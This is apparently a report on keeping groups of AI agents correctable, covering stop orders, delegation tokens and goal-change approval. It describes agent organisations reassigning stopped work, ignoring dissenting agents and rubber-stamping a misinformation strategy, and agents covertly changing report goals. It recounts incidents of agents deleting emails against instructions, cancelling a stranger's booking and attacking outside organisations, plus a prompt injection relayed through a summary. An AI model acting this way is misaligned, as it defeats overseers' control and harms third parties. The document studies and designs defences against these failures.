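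A small departure from additivity can break this. Suppose running both campaigns adds a fixed bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects its campaign to earn 0.4 would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the other agent launches, the first agent's launch adds 0.55, so it launches too.

Agents that share a job rarely have additive payoffs. The furniture maker's price comparison is more useful with delivery figures beside it, and two recommendations for different suppliers are less useful than one. The theorem is more reassuring about agents doing unrelated jobs, but those agents have less reason to interact.

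In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used a simpler example in which two nations' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the systems' expectations of each other can alone determine whether they wait for human approval.

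These results show that a group of idealised corrigible agents that calculate expected payoffs can be incorrigible, but not how often this happens with language models. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that real agents may act in turn or communicate. This could help them agree to wait, or let them mislead one another about their intentions.

### When every agent stops and the task continues

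A group can also escape correction without any strategic reasoning, because of how the system handles failures. Suppose the furniture maker's three agents all obey stop orders, but the system reassigns the task of any agent that has been silent for five minutes. On Wednesday, a supplier complains that the delivery agent's requests are overloading its website, so the purchasing manager decides to stop them.

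| Time | What the manager does | What happens to the delivery task |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Orders the delivery agent to stop | The delivery agent stops and goes silent |
| 10:05 | Nothing | The system gives the task to the price agent, which resumes the requests |
| 10:20 | Orders the price agent to stop | The price agent stops and goes silent |
| 10:25 | Nothing | The system gives the task to the writing agent, which resumes the requests |

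The agents have obeyed both of the manager's orders, but the supplier's website is still overloaded. A third order would work only if the system, unlike Aime, could not create more agents.

None of the three agents created an incorrigible agent, so each has met that condition. The problem comes from the reassignment rule, which treats silence as a sign of failure. This is usually sensible, but a stopped agent is also silent, so the rule treats it like a crashed one.

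An agent could announce that it had stopped on orders, but not if the manager had shut it down completely. The system therefore needs to store the stop order with the task, outside any agent's memory, and check for it before reassigning anything. The delivery task would then stay unassigned until someone with authority released it.

Stopping the task may still not be enough. Suppose the delivery agent had already given three suppliers' records to one helper and two to another. Those assignments are separate tasks with their own owners, so both helpers would carry on. The stop order has to cover every task that descends from the delivery task, including any that an agent creates later.

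Contract Net's termination messages also covered subcontracts, but the protocol kept no central register. If the delivery agent has crashed or the manager has shut it down, it cannot pass a message to its helpers. A shared record of which task led to which would let the system find the helpers without the delivery agent.

Even this record can miss a replacement task. The writing agent might notice the missing delivery figures and ask the price agent to collect them. The new task would descend from the writing task, so a stop order on the delivery task would not cover it. To catch it, the manager would also need to prohibit specific actions, such as sending requests to that supplier's website, and the system would have to check new tasks against those prohibitions. This check is harder than following links between tasks, because agents can describe the same work in different words.

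Stopping everything at once can cause harm too. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in charge of heavy machinery should immediately abandon the controls if doing so could endanger people nearby. A stop order may therefore need to allow a few steps that leave the work in a safe state, without letting an agent use them to finish the job.

### Experiments with organisations of agents

Experiments that compare groups of agents with single agents have mostly measured their general behaviour, not whether they obey orders to stop. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether agents that follow their developer's ethical guidelines when working alone also follow them when working as a group.

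Researchers created 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. Ten involved a consultancy whose agents had different roles and emailed each other to produce a proposal for a client. Each was based on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one, a bank wanted to increase its lending profits, which came largely from poorer customers and some minority communities.

The other two tasks were for a software team with a project manager and several programmers. One was to recommend news articles that would get the most views, using data in which false stories tended to get more. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

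Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. Another AI model graded the consultancy proposals for business value and for ethics, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution. The researchers scored the software on results such as the share of false articles or missed sepsis cases. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the single consultant the list of roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among those roles.

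The table shows how much higher or lower organisations scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1: business | Claude Opus 4.1: ethics | Claude Opus 4.5: business | Claude Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

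With Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in every setting. Part of the ethics gap in the consultancy setting arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals scored well on ethics, but about 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who assessed 74 of the proposals also scored organisations lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

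In one run of the bank task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed fairer loans instead. An organisation of agents recommended finding profitable customers in low-income postal areas and encouraging them to refinance. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, and the organisation responded by adding paperwork to the proposal to help the bank defend itself against regulators.

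Shen and colleagues found two main explanations in the transcripts. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics, much as a subagent can lose a limit that applies to the whole job. Agents that raised concerns often had no effect, because others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. If an agent refused to take part, the rest continued without it. The reassignment rule in the supplier example is similar, except that here the agents themselves worked around the one that had stopped.

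The gap depends on the model. Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini did not. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer models since these tests. The tasks were also designed to contain a conflict, so the results do not measure how often organisations behave worse in ordinary work.

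### Can a group correct its members?

Agents in a group can catch one another's mistakes, so a group might behave better than a single agent. If each reviewer catches half of all errors, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would catch three-quarters. Copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same errors, so a second copy would probably catch fewer additional errors.

There is some evidence that review improves the quality of work, as RepoMAS's validator did, but less evidence that agents stop one another from acting unethically or without authorisation. An agent in the Hugging Face attack vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, but the attack continued.

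Shen and colleagues expected extra agents to notice ethical problems that one agent might miss, but mostly found the opposite. In one run of the news task, a programmer agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced version, but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference. Reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. Shen and colleagues report that simple review-based measures did not close the gap.

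They also varied how many agents in an organisation were told to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents made the final proposals less ethical, so the other agents did not fully offset their influence.

The results for Opus 4.5 are more encouraging. Its organisations scored almost as well on ethics as single agents in two of the three settings, which suggests that better training can remove most of the harm from working in a group. But this is weak evidence that groups correct their members. Stronger evidence would be organisations doing better than single agents, or at least recovering from errors a member had introduced.

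Researchers could test a group's corrigibility directly by ordering one agent to stop partway through a job and recording whether the others finish its task. They could then repeat the test with an order that forbids any agent from doing the task. Comparing the results would show how much of the problem a task-level order solves and how often agents recreate the forbidden work under another name.

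## Limiting authority as tasks are passed on

An order forbidding a task is useful only if something can stop an agent from doing the task anyway. One way is to require agents to present a permission whenever they use a tool or open a record, and to limit which permissions they can pass on with a task. Software outside the model checks each permission, so the limit holds even if the agent ignores it.

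### How a permission travels

Many online services use a standard called OAuth to let one program act on a person's behalf in another. When someone allows a calendar app to read their email, the email service gives the app a token, a signed piece of data that grants limited access without revealing the person's password.

This works well for one app acting for one person, but less well when agents pass parts of a job down a chain. An agent that wants a narrower token for a subagent has to contact the server that issues tokens, and so does every agent further down (Niyikiza, 2026, *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*). OAuth can record the earlier agents in a chain, but the record does not limit what the latest agent can do (Asor, 2026, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*).

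Both documents are proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. They describe tokens that agents can narrow for themselves. In the furniture maker's system, this could work as follows:

1. The firm's token server checks the orchestrator's identity and issues it a root token. This sets the most that any agent on the job can do: read the purchase ledger and the delivery records, buy market data and write the report, until noon on Friday.
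2. The orchestrator creates a narrower token that lets the delivery agent read the delivery records until 6 p.m. on Thursday. It does not need to contact the server.
3. The new token contains a digital fingerprint of the orchestrator's token, so nobody can attach it to a more generous one. It also identifies a cryptographic key that belongs to the delivery agent. The delivery agent proves that the token is its own by signing each request with the secret half of that key.
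4. The software that guards the delivery records, called the enforcement point, checks every token in the chain, the proof of the key and a list of revoked tokens. It then checks whether the last token covers the request, and refuses if anything fails.

The key matters because an ordinary password works for anyone who copies it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used credentials that another agent had found. A token of this kind would be useless to anyone who copied it without its secret key. But the signature proves only that the sender has the key, so if two agents can read each other's files, one could use the other's key and token.

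### The rules of attenuation

Privilege attenuation is the rule that an agent may pass on only part of the permissions it holds, never more. Let *P* be the permissions in a token, *r* the number of further handovers it allows and *t* its expiry time. If a parent token *p* produces a child token *c*, then:

- P(c) ⊆ P(p): the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's.
- r(c) = r(p) − 1, and r(c) cannot be negative: the child can pass the task on one time fewer.
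- t(c) ≤ t(p): the child expires no later than the parent.

If the orchestrator's token allows two handovers, the delivery agent's token allows one, and a helper appointed by the delivery agent cannot pass anything on. The first rule applies at every handover, so the helper can never have a permission that the orchestrator lacked.

A subset can be the whole set, so these rules alone would let the orchestrator pass all its own permissions to every subagent, with one fewer handover allowed. Tomašev and colleagues want a stricter rule, under which each agent passes on only the permissions the subtask requires.

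Software also needs a way to tell which of two permissions is narrower. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example of reading one customer's case, which is narrower than reading all support records. This is obvious to a person but not to a program. Asor's draft compares structured names, so a permission for everything under "crm." covers "crm.read" but not "crmx.read". A child token must also repeat every limit in its parent, because an omitted limit would be treated as no limit. An enforcement point must refuse the request if it encounters an unfamiliar type of limit.

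Designers disagree about what should happen when an agent requests more authority than its parent can give. Asor's draft trims the request to what the parent can give. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for agents that extend themselves, refuses such requests. Trimming lets work start sooner, but a subagent may discover halfway through a task that it lacks authority it needs.

*L3M* also gives child agents automatic access to their parent's own branches of the project, which the parent's stored grant does not list. This is a sensible convenience, but it complicates the guarantee because a child can have access that is not on the list at the top of the chain. The proof therefore has to add each ancestor's branches and mail to the limit.

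### Six types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation, which can be combined. The examples here come from the supplier case.

| Type | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | An assistant has all the purchasing manager's access |
| Scoped | Only certain actions, or actions on certain resources | The delivery agent reads delivery records and nothing else |
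| Conditional | Act only while a condition holds | The price agent reads the ledger only from inside the firm's network |
| Depth-bounded | Pass authority on a fixed number of times | The orchestrator can appoint subagents, but they cannot appoint helpers |
| Temporal | Act only during a set period | All access ends at noon on Friday |
| Group | Act only if several principals approve | The manager and the finance director must both agree to ledger access |

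The core model leaves out depth-bounded and group delegation. A developer can add a small depth limit by writing out each level separately. Group delegation needs another component to count the approvals before the system records the delegation.

Ibrahim and Li's system keeps a central, constantly updated map of who has delegated what to whom, instead of putting the permissions in tokens. An agent can open a record only if a chain of valid delegations leads back to a person who may open it and the agent is working in the right part of the organisation, such as a particular project. Ibrahim and Li prove that the system never grants access unless both conditions hold. If someone removes the only chain that supports an agent's access, the next check fails.

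They tested the system's speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. Even in the largest test, half the permission checks took less than 7 milliseconds. Adding agents and delegations raised the median time by at most 32%, but the average more than doubled in several of the larger tests because some checks were much slower than the rest. This is fast enough for most office work. But no actual AI agents took part, so the tests do not show whether people would choose sensible permissions or whether agents could finish their work within them.

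### Power to grant and human ownership

An agent that can use a permission responsibly may still be a poor judge of who else should have it. The price agent might read the ledger accurately but be unable to tell whether another agent would keep the figures confidential. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "meta-permissions", which determine what an agent may grant to others. They add that an agent unable to judge a potential recipient may need a third party to approve the transfer.

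If G(p) is the set of permissions the parent may grant, the first rule of attenuation becomes P(c) ⊆ G(p) ⊆ P(p). If G(p) leaves out the ledger, the price agent can still read it but can't give anyone else access.

Under either version, an orchestrator must hold every permission it grants, and it keeps them afterwards, which makes it the most damaging agent to lose control of. The firm could reduce the risk by having the ledger's owner give the price agent access directly, although the owner would then need to be available whenever the task passed to another agent.

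A chain of tokens can be traced back to a key, but that key must still be linked to the person responsible for it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the human owner and the agent separate identifiers, each derived from its own cryptographic key. The owner signs a credential that names the agent, the action it may take and the period in which it may act. In the paper's example, Alice lets an agent called AgentX make trades of up to $50,000 between two dates. A trade goes through only if Alice is the registered owner, the credential covers the trade, the date is within the period and Alice has not revoked the credential.

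The scheme also records a fingerprint of the agent's model and compares the agent's behaviour with its specification. If AgentX should respond within 200 milliseconds but takes 220, the system flags a mismatch because someone may have replaced the model, although a busy server could cause the same delay. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that the system would miss a replacement that behaves enough like the original. Their framework is a formal proposal, and it establishes who is accountable for AgentX but not whether Alice wanted a particular trade.

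### When two valid grants allow too much

The subset rule compares one child with its parent, so it can miss a problem that several children create together. For example, suppose the orchestrator may spend 500 on market data and lets the price agent and the delivery agent spend 300 each. Both grants are valid because 300 is less than 500, but together they allow 600.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* adds the missing rule that when a parent has several children at once, their budgets must add up to no more than the parent has left. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if every agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its children stays within its budget, total spending across the tree cannot exceed the budget at the top, however many levels there are.

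The orchestrator could therefore give each agent 250. But if the price data costs 280 and the delivery data costs 100, the price agent can't buy its data, even though the job needs only 380. A shared counter avoids this by letting each agent keep its limit of 300 while both draw on a single balance of 500.

| Request | Balance before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The price agent asks to spend 280 | 500 | Allowed, leaving 220 |
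| The delivery agent asks to spend 240 | 220 | Refused, although its own limit is 300 |
| The delivery agent asks to spend 200 | 220 | Allowed, leaving 20 |

The counter must check the balance and deduct the money in one step. Otherwise, with 300 left, two simultaneous requests for 200 could both pass before either reduced the balance. *FactGate* (2026) uses a shared ledger of this kind to limit how much data a family of agents can obtain. Its prototype requires a person to approve every grant to a child agent, so the agents cannot delegate on their own.

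A token cannot replace the counter, because its contents are fixed once an agent has signed it. Asor's draft also doesn't limit how many children a parent can create, and leaves this to the system that issues the tokens. Overspending has occurred in working systems. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, cite earlier work that documented 63 budget overruns.

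Zhu and Wang show that reassigning a task can cause overspending even when the original budgets add up correctly. In their example, agents A and B may each make one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the system assumes that A has failed and returns A's unused allowance. B spends this as well. Then A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget for two.

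Their solution keeps the money reserved until there is proof that A's payment succeeded or failed, however long that takes. If no proof ever arrives, the system has to write the money off. They checked the design with formal models and simulated crashes, but not in a working business. It protects only payments that go through a gateway that enforces the rules.

A shared counter also fails when agents lose contact with it. Zhu and Wang prove that agents cut off from one another cannot all safely spend from the same balance. Dividing the budget in advance lets them keep working, but may leave money with an agent that doesn't need it. A firm has to choose between a shared counter and a divided budget based on how reliable its connections are.

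### What happens when the agents swap tasks

Suppose the price agent and the delivery agent agree to swap tasks on Wednesday, when the balance is 20. Only the price agent can read the ledger, only the delivery agent can read the delivery records, and neither can pass on its permissions.

| Attempt after the swap | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery agent opens the ledger | Refused | Its token does not cover the ledger |
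| It tries again with a copy of the price agent's token | Refused | It does not have the matching secret key |
| The price agent creates a ledger token for it | Refused | The price agent's token allows no further handovers |
| The delivery agent buys price data for 50 | Refused | Only 20 is left |
| The price agent reads the ledger and sends it the figures | Allowed | The price agent's own token covers the ledger |

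The system blocks the transfer of access but not of work. In the last row, the enforcement point checks the price agent's token but has no information about who will receive the figures. This weakness resembles the confused deputy problem in computer security, in which a program uses its own authority to do something for a requester that lacks that authority.

Niyikiza proposes that an agent act on a request using a token supplied by the requester instead of its own. The delivery agent cannot supply a token for the ledger, so its request would fail. But the price agent still has its own token, so its scaffolding must stop it from using that token for other agents' requests.

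If the firm closed this gap, the two agents would have to ask the orchestrator for new tokens to complete the swap. The orchestrator could then refuse, or approve the swap and correct the task list.

### A changed goal can pass every check

Thursday's change is harder to prevent. The writing agent's token lets it read the figures and write the report. When it adds a recommendation to the neutral comparison, the signatures, the chain and the expiry time stay the same. The action is still writing the report, so the enforcement point allows it. The other agents can also send it favourable delivery statistics, because they are allowed to read those records.

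Permissions limit what an agent can access and do, but not what goal it pursues. A valid token does not record that the choice of supplier belongs to the committee, so it cannot show that a change meets the four-part test for a sanctioned change.

Ibrahim and Li give an example in which a planning agent lets one subagent read a design document and may let another change the program's code. The document contains a hidden instruction to release the code. The instruction may influence the reading agent, but that agent cannot carry it out because it has no access to the code. However, the reading agent could repeat the instruction in its summary, and the coding agent might then act on it with a valid permission.

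Adding a statement of purpose to the token would not solve this by itself, because someone would have to judge whether each action served that purpose. Sometimes a designer can turn part of a goal into a narrower permission. The firm could make the writing agent fill in a form with spaces only for prices and punctuality, leaving no room for a recommendation. But the form would also prevent the agent from warning the committee that a supplier's records were missing, and the agent could still help the supplier it favours by defining "punctual" generously.

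Narrow permissions limit the damage that an agent with the wrong goal can cause. The agents in Anthropic's migration experiment were able to lock one another out only because they had full control of the server. Narrower permissions would not have prevented the contests over programming languages, though, because an agent needs no permission to stop following its user's instruction.

### Interruptions and revocation

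Strict limits also interrupt useful work. If two suppliers send scanned records, the delivery agent may need text-recognition software that nobody thought to include in its token. It has to stop and ask for permission, although almost anyone at the firm would say yes. Frequent requests add to approval fatigue. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, and temporary ones for high-stakes tasks, with human approval where appropriate. They don't report how many requests a person can handle well, so a firm would have to find this out for itself.

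Revoking a permission is harder than granting it, because the agent that held it may already have passed parts of it to other agents. Under Asor's draft, the enforcement point checks every token in the chain, so revoking the delivery agent's token also blocks any helper whose token came from it. But the price agent could still resume the same work with a separate token from the orchestrator, so the firm would also need a stop order on the task.

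Revocation may also take time to work. The enforcement point can check tokens without a network connection, but only against its latest copy of the list of revoked tokens. If it updates the list every ten minutes, an agent could use a revoked token for up to ten minutes. If tokens expired after two minutes, the delay would be at most two minutes, but an agent working for an hour would need about 30 tokens. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for the tokens that agents use to carry out actions.

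A central server can respond faster. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another proposal to the IETF, describes revocation that spreads down the chain in real time. Ibrahim and Li's central map would have a similar effect. Both depend on a service that agents or enforcement points can reach whenever they need it, so an outage could stop legitimate work. No revocation method can undo a payment that an agent has already sent.

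Tomašev and colleagues also propose automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel tokens throughout a chain when an agent behaves suspiciously. These could prevent serious harm, but a false alarm about an orchestrator would stop every agent beneath it.

### Support in current protocols

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues compared widely used agent protocols with their own proposals. They found that each protocol had useful parts, but none supported the whole process.

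| Protocol | What it provides | What they found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools | A standard way to call tools, which makes uniform logging possible | Built-in ways to narrow access to a tool, or to support long delegation chains |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Ways to find other agents, assign tasks and receive updates | A standard place for proof that an agent completed its task properly |
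| AP2, for payments by agents | Signed authorisations that cap spending | Checks on the quality of work before payment |

MCP uses OAuth for authorisation, but Ibrahim and Li point out that the version it requires, OAuth 2.1, handles delegation the same way as its predecessor, which was not designed for agents that delegate to other agents. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, September 2026) adds that neither MCP nor A2A has a concept of two agents serving the same principal. An agent would therefore need some other way to tell whether another agent serves the same principal.

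Several developers are trying to fill the gap in delegation, but they have not settled on one format. In addition to the drafts by Niyikiza and Asor, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each handover in the token. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) would send the chain in a separate part of each web request. Asor hopes to merge his approach with Niyikiza's. For now, a service that supports one format may be unable to check a token in another.

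These are all drafts, which expire after six months unless renewed, and none had become an IETF standard by early October 2026. A firm can build attenuation into its own systems today, but it cannot assume that an outside agent will understand or enforce the same limits.

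## Approving and recording changes of goal and owner

Permission checks missed the writing agent's recommendation because they had no record of the report's purpose. A firm can record that purpose and require agents to get approval before they depart from it. The agents then need somewhere to send their requests, which the common protocols don't provide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A and MCP specify in detail how an agent asks another agent or a tool to do something, but not what happens when the agent needs authority it lacks.

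### A procedure for making changes

In the furniture maker's system, a change procedure could work as follows:

1. The system saves the purchasing manager's request in a goal record, which agents can read but not edit. The record contains the manager's own words, the criteria for a finished report, the limits, the owner of each task and the people who can approve changes.
2. An agent that wants a different goal or owner files a request. It states the current entry, the proposed entry, the reason and any new access the change would require.
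3. A decision-maker outside the requesting agents compares the request with the goal record. Software can approve a change that a standing power clearly covers. Any other change goes to a person with authority over that part of the job.
4. If the decision-maker approves, the system saves a new version of the record, adjusts permissions and notifies the agents affected. Until then, the old version applies.
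5. A log records who asked, who decided and why. It also links each task to the task it came from and to the version of the goal record in force at the time.

The agents' two changes would have produced requests like these:

| Part of the request | Wednesday's swap | Thursday's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Current entry | The price agent collects prices, the delivery agent collects delivery figures | The report compares five suppliers |
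| Proposed entry | The two agents exchange tasks | The report also recommends one supplier |
| Reason | The price agent has a better tool for large spreadsheets | One supplier looks clearly better |
| New access | Each agent needs the other's records | None |
| Who decides | The orchestrator for the tasks, the owners of the records for access | The purchasing manager |
| If nobody answers | The agents keep their original tasks | The report contains only the comparison |

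The last row stops agents from treating silence as approval. The firm gets a usable report even if nobody reads the requests.

The goal record has to be outside the agent because compaction can remove the agent's own copy. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The instruction apparently dropped out of its context as it worked through her large inbox, and it started deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent later told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but her question had just reminded it, so its answer is poor evidence of what was in its context when it acted.

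*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark format that could also serve as a goal record. The format, called an "authorization contract", contains the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing it and a list of actions outside the authorisation. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but exceeds its authority by posting the user's sensitive code on the forum.

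Zhang and colleagues could list the unauthorised actions because they started from incidents that had already happened. A firm writing a goal record in advance can't foresee every such action, so the record also needs a default for actions it doesn't cover, such as requiring the agent to ask first.

Whoever decides on a change must be independent of both the change and the agent requesting it. The orchestrator can approve a swap between two subagents, but a request to change the orchestrator's own goal should go to the manager. A second model could screen requests, although RepoMAS's validator accepted many faulty patches. Agents that call a truce and want a human to settle their dispute could use the same route.

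### What a reliable log can establish

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) argues that companies can't realistically adjust permissions for every task, because assignments may change hourly while permissions change slowly. She therefore used a separate, versioned record of which agent was responsible for what.

Her experiments put two agents running the same model in a shared environment. In one environment each agent prepared a software release, and in the other each handled a security incident. Their permissions let them act on each other's work, but the record assigned each agent only its own. A program counted violations, so no model had to guess at the agents' intentions. An action was a violation if the agent's permissions allowed it, the record did not assign the affected resource to that agent, and the action changed something belonging to the other agent.

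Kanchi kept hash-chained logs, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before. Altering an old entry breaks the chain, which makes tampering easy to detect. Replaying the logs gave the same classification of every action. Hash-chaining does not, however, prevent an agent from entering a false reason for a request.

In the security environment, Kanchi tested two checks that examined actions before they took effect, one using fixed rules and one using a model as a judge. Both blocked every attempt to act on the other agent's incident. Without them, the other agent missed an avoidable deadline in 14 or 15 of 40 episodes, depending on the set-up. With either check, this happened in at most one of 40 episodes.

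The remaining harm came from actions that the record allowed. An agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident and so take priority over the other one, and neither check detected this. Similarly, a record of task owners would show Wednesday's swap but not Thursday's recommendation. The record needs to include the goal as well as the owner, and someone has to compare the finished work with both.

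### Reauthorisation when a task changes

An agent may also not realise that it needs to file a request. In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) observes that an agent can keep a legitimate goal while inventing workarounds that exceed its authority for the original task. She proposes external reauthorisation at "material task transitions", where the surrounding system decides whether the new action is allowed, so that the decision doesn't depend on an agent that is trying to finish its work.

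Soto distinguishes task-lineage failures from scope-identification failures and argues that they need different controls. In the supplier report, for example, the writing agent might ask the delivery agent for favourable statistics about one supplier. The delivery agent would then have a task that it cannot trace to anything the manager requested. Linking every new task to its parent, as stop orders also require, would expose this lineage failure.

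Suppose the manager assigns the delivery agent to obtain missing delivery records, and the agent looks for them in a supplier's private files because the link works. The task's origin is clear, but the agent has misjudged what the assignment covers. It needed a clear statement of which records it could use, or a check before it opened new ones. A better log would not have prevented the mistake. Kanchi cites a real case of misjudged scope in which Claude models compromised three outside organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic, the models wrongly believed that everything they could reach was part of the test.

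Tomašev and colleagues suggest a related check for long chains of delegation, the "liability firebreak". At a point fixed in advance, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority. The first option makes sense only if a company has agreed to cover the agent's liability. Stopping to ask is simpler, but a fixed point may come too early or too late in the chain to catch a change of task.

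### Which changes are material

A system that asked for reauthorisation at every small step would be unusable, so the firm needs a rule for which changes require it. It could use any of four tests: whether the change would be hard to reverse, involve new resources, affect new people, or alter the criteria for success.

ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* reports an incident that shows why the effect on other people matters. A software developer in Melbourne asked his agent to book a gym class and was put fourth on the waiting list. When he asked whether it could move him up, the agent replied that it already had, by cancelling the booking of the person in first place. It couldn't undo the cancellation. The agent was still trying to get its user into the class, through a booking system it was meant to use.

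| Change | Hard to reverse? | New resources? | New people affected? | New test of success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with the same permissions replaces a crashed one | No | No | No | No |
| Two agents swap tasks and need each other's records | No | Yes | No | No |
| The delivery agent starts to count orders up to a week late as punctual | No | No | No | Yes |
| The writing agent adds a recommendation | No | No | No | Yes |
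| The gym agent cancels another person's booking | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Reversibility is a sensible test for actions outside the company, but it would miss both unauthorised changes to the supplier report. A change can also become harder to reverse as other people rely on it. For example, deleting the recommendation achieves very little once the firm has signed a contract with the recommended supplier.

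New resources are the easiest to detect, because an agent has to request access to a new file or account, and the software that checks permissions can send the request to a person. Newly affected people are harder to detect, because few systems list everyone an action might affect. A firm could start by checking messages to outsiders and changes to records that belong to someone else, which would have caught the gym agent.

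The changed test of success comes closest to the definition of a goal revision and is the hardest to check automatically. Software can compare two numbers, but deciding whether "compare the suppliers" and "compare the suppliers and suggest the best one" mean the same thing takes judgement. The firm can make this easier by putting measurable criteria in the goal record. If the record defined a punctual order as one that arrived on the promised date, the delivery agent's looser definition would be obvious.

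The four tests work best together, so that a change goes to a person if it meets any of them. Only the replacement of the crashed agent would then go ahead automatically. The manager could still get too many requests, for example if the agents routinely email suppliers, but could approve ordinary emails in advance.

The system should also compare each new version of a goal with the last one a person approved, because small changes can add up. Suppose the delivery agent extends the definition of "punctual" by one day on three consecutive days. Each change looks minor beside the previous version, but together they add three days.

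None of these tests helps if the agent changes its goal without filing a request or taking an unusual action, so the system also needs to compare the work with the goal record at fixed points, such as after each handover and before it delivers the report.

### What human review would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 agents each make six changes an hour and a person needs two minutes to review each change. Reviewing all 240 changes would take 480 minutes, so the firm would need eight reviewers working without a break. If only 5% of the changes were material and the rest could go ahead automatically, review would take 24 minutes an hour.

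The saving depends on how accurately the component sorts material changes from routine ones. It might, for example, miss 10% of the material changes and wrongly flag 10% of the routine ones.

| What goes to a person | Changes reviewed each hour | Review time each hour | Material changes missed each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 240 | 480 minutes | 0 |
| Material changes only, with perfect sorting | 12 | 24 minutes | 0 |
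| Flagged changes, with 10% errors of both types | 33.6 | 67 minutes | 1.2 |

One reviewer could no longer keep up, mostly because of the false alarms. The system would also miss nearly ten material changes in an eight-hour day. A reviewer could check a random 5% of the unflagged changes, which would take about 21 more minutes an hour. But the reviewer would find a missed change only about once every 17 hours, so these checks could reveal a persistent problem without preventing most individual mistakes.

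The table also assumes that people never approve a bad change. Two minutes may be enough to confirm that a replacement agent has the right permissions, but probably not to judge whether a new goal still suits the committee. If each material change took ten minutes to review, people would need two hours of review for every hour the agents worked, even with perfect sorting.

Approval fatigue is a further problem, especially when many requests are false alarms. Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for more effort only when the system is uncertain or meets something unexpected. For example, the purchasing manager might have to write a sentence explaining why a recommendation is acceptable. This should discourage automatic approval, but it also slows the review.

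Some evidence suggests that people readily hand over routine decisions. In a user study reported in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, a simulated assistant asked to use data from tools such as calendars and financial apps. About 95% of participants allowed automatic sharing at least once, although many were more cautious about some of the data. They weren't necessarily careless, since automatic permission can be reasonable for harmless data. The participants were deciding about their own data, so the study doesn't show how well a tired manager would review changes to a company's work.

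Tomašev and colleagues point out that people who handle only unusual cases may, over time, lose the experience they need to judge them. A manager who hasn't personally compared suppliers for two years may not notice that an agent has defined punctuality oddly. To preserve people's skills, Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving them work an agent could do. They also warn against adding a human to a chain merely to take the blame. A reviewer with two minutes and no access to the underlying figures is formally responsible for the decision but has little control over it.

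### Monitoring by signed report

The manager cannot watch every helper that a subagent appoints. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the agents directly below it and pass a signed report upwards. Suppose the delivery agent appoints a helper to transcribe scanned records:

1. The helper returns the transcription with a signed statement of what it did.
2. The delivery agent checks the transcription and writes a short report on the helper's performance. It signs this report and sends it to the orchestrator with its own figures and the helper's statement.
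3. The orchestrator checks the delivery agent's figures. It then checks the signatures to confirm that the delivery agent verified the helper's work.

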